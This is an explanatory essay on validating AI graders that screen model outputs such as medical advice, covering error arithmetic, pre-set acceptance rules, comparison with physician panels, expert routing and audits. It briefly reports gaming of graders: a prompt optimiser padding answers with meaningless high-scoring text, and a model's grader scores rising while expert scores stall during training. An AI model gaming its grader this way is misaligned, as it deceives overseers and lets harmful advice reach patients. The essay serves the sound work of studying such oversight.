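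Using a grader to select outputs can let errors through even when no training is involved. Many systems generate several answers and keep one that the grader passes. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the formula for the share of harm among passed outputs to mathematics, counting wrong answers instead of harmful ones and assuming that the grader passes every correct answer. If the grader also passes 5% of wrong answers, 5% of passed answers are wrong on questions where half of all answers are correct, but 49% are wrong where only one in twenty is correct. Human experts then checked solutions that a grader had passed. They found that 28% were wrong when the model had needed two attempts to get a pass, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two AI models did the same check, and one found about half as many errors as the experts,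 the other about a quarter as many.

Even random mistakes can greatly reduce accuracy when a grader chooses among many answers. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) had a perfect grader choose from 32 answers to each mathematics question, and accuracy was 77%. Reversing a random 10% of the grader's verdicts cut accuracy to 53%, because wrong answers had many chances to pass on each question.

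Rewriting prompts to raise a grader's scores creates a similar pressure. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic prompt optimiser learned to surround each explanation with words that the grader scored highly. The pass rate rose from 23% to 80%, though the added text was meaningless.

Zhou found that a mathematics grader accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, instead of 72%, when it had to commit to its own answer before judging the candidate. But *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) shows that selection then favours the wrong answers the grader would have given. The method is also harder to apply to counselling or medical advice, where many replies can be acceptable.

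### Setting an acceptance rule in advance

A developer who sees the results before choosing a standard will be tempted to choose one that the grader meets. A written rule avoids this, and most of it follows from the screening arithmetic. It needs four numbers:

- **The maximum severe error rate.** If a team can tolerate 100 harmful outputs getting through and expects 2,000, the limit is 5%. If it expects 4,000, the limit is 2.5%.
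- **The required posterior probability that the true rate is below that limit.** 95% is a common choice, and a team facing deaths rather than inconvenience could ask for 99%.
- **The maximum false alarm rate.** If experts have time to check 5,000 false alarms among 98,000 safe outputs, it is about 5%. Without this limit, a grader that flags everything would qualify.
- **The minimum number of harmful outputs in the test.** This stops a team from approving a grader mainly on the strength of its prior.

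The rule should also state the prior and the cut-off. A Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean miss rate of 1%, puts a 99% probability on a rate below 5% before anyone has labelled an output. The team should fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding outputs until the grader passes will eventually approve some bad graders by luck.

With a flat prior, the Johannesburg jury's 4 misses in 95 harmful diagnoses give a Beta(5, 92) posterior for its miss rate. In most spreadsheets, BETA.DIST(0.05, 5, 92, TRUE) returns the probability that that rate is below 5%.

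| Maximum rate | Probability that the jury's rate is below it | With a Beta(1, 9) prior | Result if the rule requires 95% | Most misses allowed in 95 (flat prior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53% | 60% | Fails | 1 |
| 10% | 97% | 98% | Passes | 4 |

The jury missed 4.2% of harmful outputs, but its true rate is only slightly more likely than not to be below 5%. If it kept missing 4.2%, it would take about 2,000 harmful outputs to show convincingly that the true rate is below 5%. The jury passes at a limit of 10% with four misses, but a fifth miss would have made it fail by lowering the probability that its true rate is below 10% to 93%. Claude Opus 4.1 had five misses, so it would fail on its own.

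This shows only that the jury meets the first two conditions when a miss is defined as a three-point gap. Nobody can check the third condition without a published false alarm rate. A developer who wanted to use this jury as a screen would have to recount its misses and false alarms at a real cut-off.

The rule can also reject good graders. A grader with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 43% chance of missing at most one of 95 harmful outputs. With 300, the rule would allow eight misses, and the same grader would pass about 85% of the time. Doing this calculation before the experts start is worthwhile, because a failed test on too few outputs wastes their time.

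### Is matching a second human panel enough?

Rouillard and colleagues instead judge whether the jury is good enough by comparing it with the re-score panels. They find that it matches or beats the panels on most measures, and conclude that the calibrated jury is a trustworthy proxy for experts in benchmarking medical AI. Their case has force. Experts disagree with one another, so no evaluator can match a panel perfectly. If a hospital would accept the verdict of a second pair of physicians, it seems inconsistent to reject a cheaper evaluator that makes fewer severe errors. The jury also showed no sign of favouring diagnoses from models that share a maker with its own, which is a common worry about AI graders.

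But matching a second panel is a relative standard, and the risk to patients depends on the absolute number of misses. A grader that matched the re-score panels' 16.7% miss rate would pass about 333 of the 2,000 harmful outputs in the screening example. The panels would also fail the rule above, because their 2 misses in 12 give only a 13% probability that their true miss rate is below 10%. Physicians may do much better with the whole record in front of them, but if so, the re-score panels are the wrong comparison.

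The design also prevented the re-score panels from asking for more information, which removed one of the main advantages of human reviewers. A hospital physician who was unsure about a stroke diagnosis could look up the patient's age or call the ward, but most graders can't.

Critics also point out that people and AI models make different mistakes. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, argue that comparing an AI with human performance is not enough for safety-critical work, because developers must also be able to detect errors that only AI makes. Existing safeguards, such as review by a colleague, evolved to catch human errors. A blind spot in a grader also affects every output the grader screens, whereas one physician's oversight affects only that physician's cases.

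The evidence on how the errors differ is mixed. In Pakull and colleagues' study, the graders' errors, measured in points on the scale, were slightly smaller on items where the experts were unanimous, which are presumably the clearest cases. The paper reports that graders diverged most from experts on these items, which would be worrying, but its measure penalises any deviation more heavily when the experts agree.

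Some claims that graders outperform people rest on the same uneven comparison as K-Bench, in which the grader is compared with the human consensus but people are compared with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three tests in which AI models and people had rated computer code or descriptions of it, and compared each person with the median rating of the other people. On that basis, the best graders from all three original studies agreed with people less well than a person did. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

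Graders can seem to beat human raters on disputed items because researchers identify those items by finding where the raters disagreed, which is bound to make the raters look bad. When He and colleagues removed one person from the panel and treated them as the grader, they also appeared to beat the remaining raters on disputed code summaries.

The Johannesburg comparison doesn't have the first flaw, because it measures the jury and the re-score panels against the same primary panels. Its weaknesses are the small number of harmful diagnoses (12) and the jury's strictness.

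Better statistics would not settle who is responsible when a reviewer approves dangerous advice. A physician who approves it can explain the decision and answer for it to an employer, a regulator or a court. When a grader approves it, responsibility falls on whoever chose the grader and its cut-off, and they may never have seen the advice. That is a good reason to name a person who accepts the remaining risk, but I would not prefer a reviewer who misses more dangerous advice just because that reviewer can be held responsible.

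Researchers who have tested graders mostly recommend narrower uses than replacing experts. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) recommend using AI graders to replace or support non-expert human graders, and checking the AI graders against experts before deployment. Pakull and colleagues accept graders for comparing versions of a model and for selecting texts for clinicians to review, but rule out unsupervised use. Collaco and colleagues reach a similar conclusion despite their good results, and say that anyone who wants to show that a grader is equivalent to physicians should set an acceptable margin of difference beforehand.

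If a grader matches a second panel, that is therefore reasonable evidence for using it where the panel's verdict would have been the only check, as in much benchmarking. A grader used for screening should also meet an absolute limit on its severe error rate.

### Sending doubtful outputs to experts

A grader used as a screen can send doubtful outputs to experts instead of passing or blocking them. The hard part is deciding which outputs are doubtful. Useful signs include a score near the cut-off, disagreement among graders, and a subject or language in which the grader has done badly before.

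Low scores pick out cases that deserve attention. Rouillard and colleagues found that the primary panel disagreed with the ward's diagnosis in 137 of 300 cases. Disagreement was more likely the lower the AI diagnoses scored for safety when graded against the ward's diagnosis. A conflict between the AI models and the ward was therefore a good reason to ask a specialist.

Clegg and colleagues describe a more elaborate version for patients about to have surgery. One AI agent acts as an anaesthetist and summarises the risks, while other agents write summaries as a cardiologist, a kidney specialist and so on. A grader scores how well the summaries agree. If the anaesthetist agent omits a critical risk that a specialist agent found, the score can't exceed 69 out of 100 and the case goes to a person. The cap prevents good marks elsewhere from hiding a dangerous omission.

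Their example also shows the limit of this method. Patients who once took the cancer drug bleomycin can suffer fatal lung damage from the high oxygen levels routinely used under anaesthetic. If every agent misses the drug in an old record, they will all agree and no one will review the case. The Johannesburg jury had the same problem. Sending every disagreement to experts could have caught two of its four severe errors, but all three graders missed the other two.

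### Auditing outputs that passed

Experts should review a random sample of passed outputs, without seeing the scores, for as long as the grader is in use. This is the only way to find harmful outputs that raised no doubt when they were graded.

A small audit can easily miss a high severe error rate. In the screening example, a severe error rate of 5% would leave 100 harmful outputs among about 93,200 passed ones, or roughly one in 930, so an audit of 500 passed outputs would usually find none. By the rule of three, finding none in 500 is consistent with up to 0.6% of passed outputs being harmful, which would be about 560 outputs and a severe error rate of 28%. To rule out a rate above 5%, experts would have to review about 2,800 passed outputs and find no harmful ones, which would take some 340 hours. Spreading the audit over several months makes this more manageable, provided the system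 stays the same. Sampling riskier outputs more heavily, then weighting the results to correct for it, can also help.

The audit results must stay out of the training data. Zhou's hidden check detected the problem because the training didn't use it. If a developer trains on the audited outputs and then reuses them as a test, the model may do well on those outputs without improving on others.

### When to measure again

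A change of grader takes less work to test because the experts' labels are still valid. The team can run the new model or prompt on the same outputs and recount the misses and false alarms. Even the same grader may give different results on another run, so a sensible test includes several runs. Pakull and colleagues ran their graders with three random seeds, and the model that missed the fewest harmful segments of the oncology letters had an average per-item disagreement rate of about 10% between runs.

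Experts have to label new outputs whenever the graded model changes or the chatbot starts serving a new group of patients or answering in another language. The graded model changes continuously during training, so the team needs a schedule. Experts could label outputs at fixed intervals, and the team could pause training if the grader's scores keep rising while the experts' do not. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that is easier to check between rounds of expert labeling. They gave the model the grading criteria, had it write answers, and then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the criteria. With the weak grader, this measure stopped improving at about the same point as the reference panel's scores, while the grader's scores kept rising.

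Every new test also needs some outputs that nobody used to improve the grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a grader prompt that was adjusted until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects. On the full set of 54 projects, the same prompt matched human labels 51.9% of the time.
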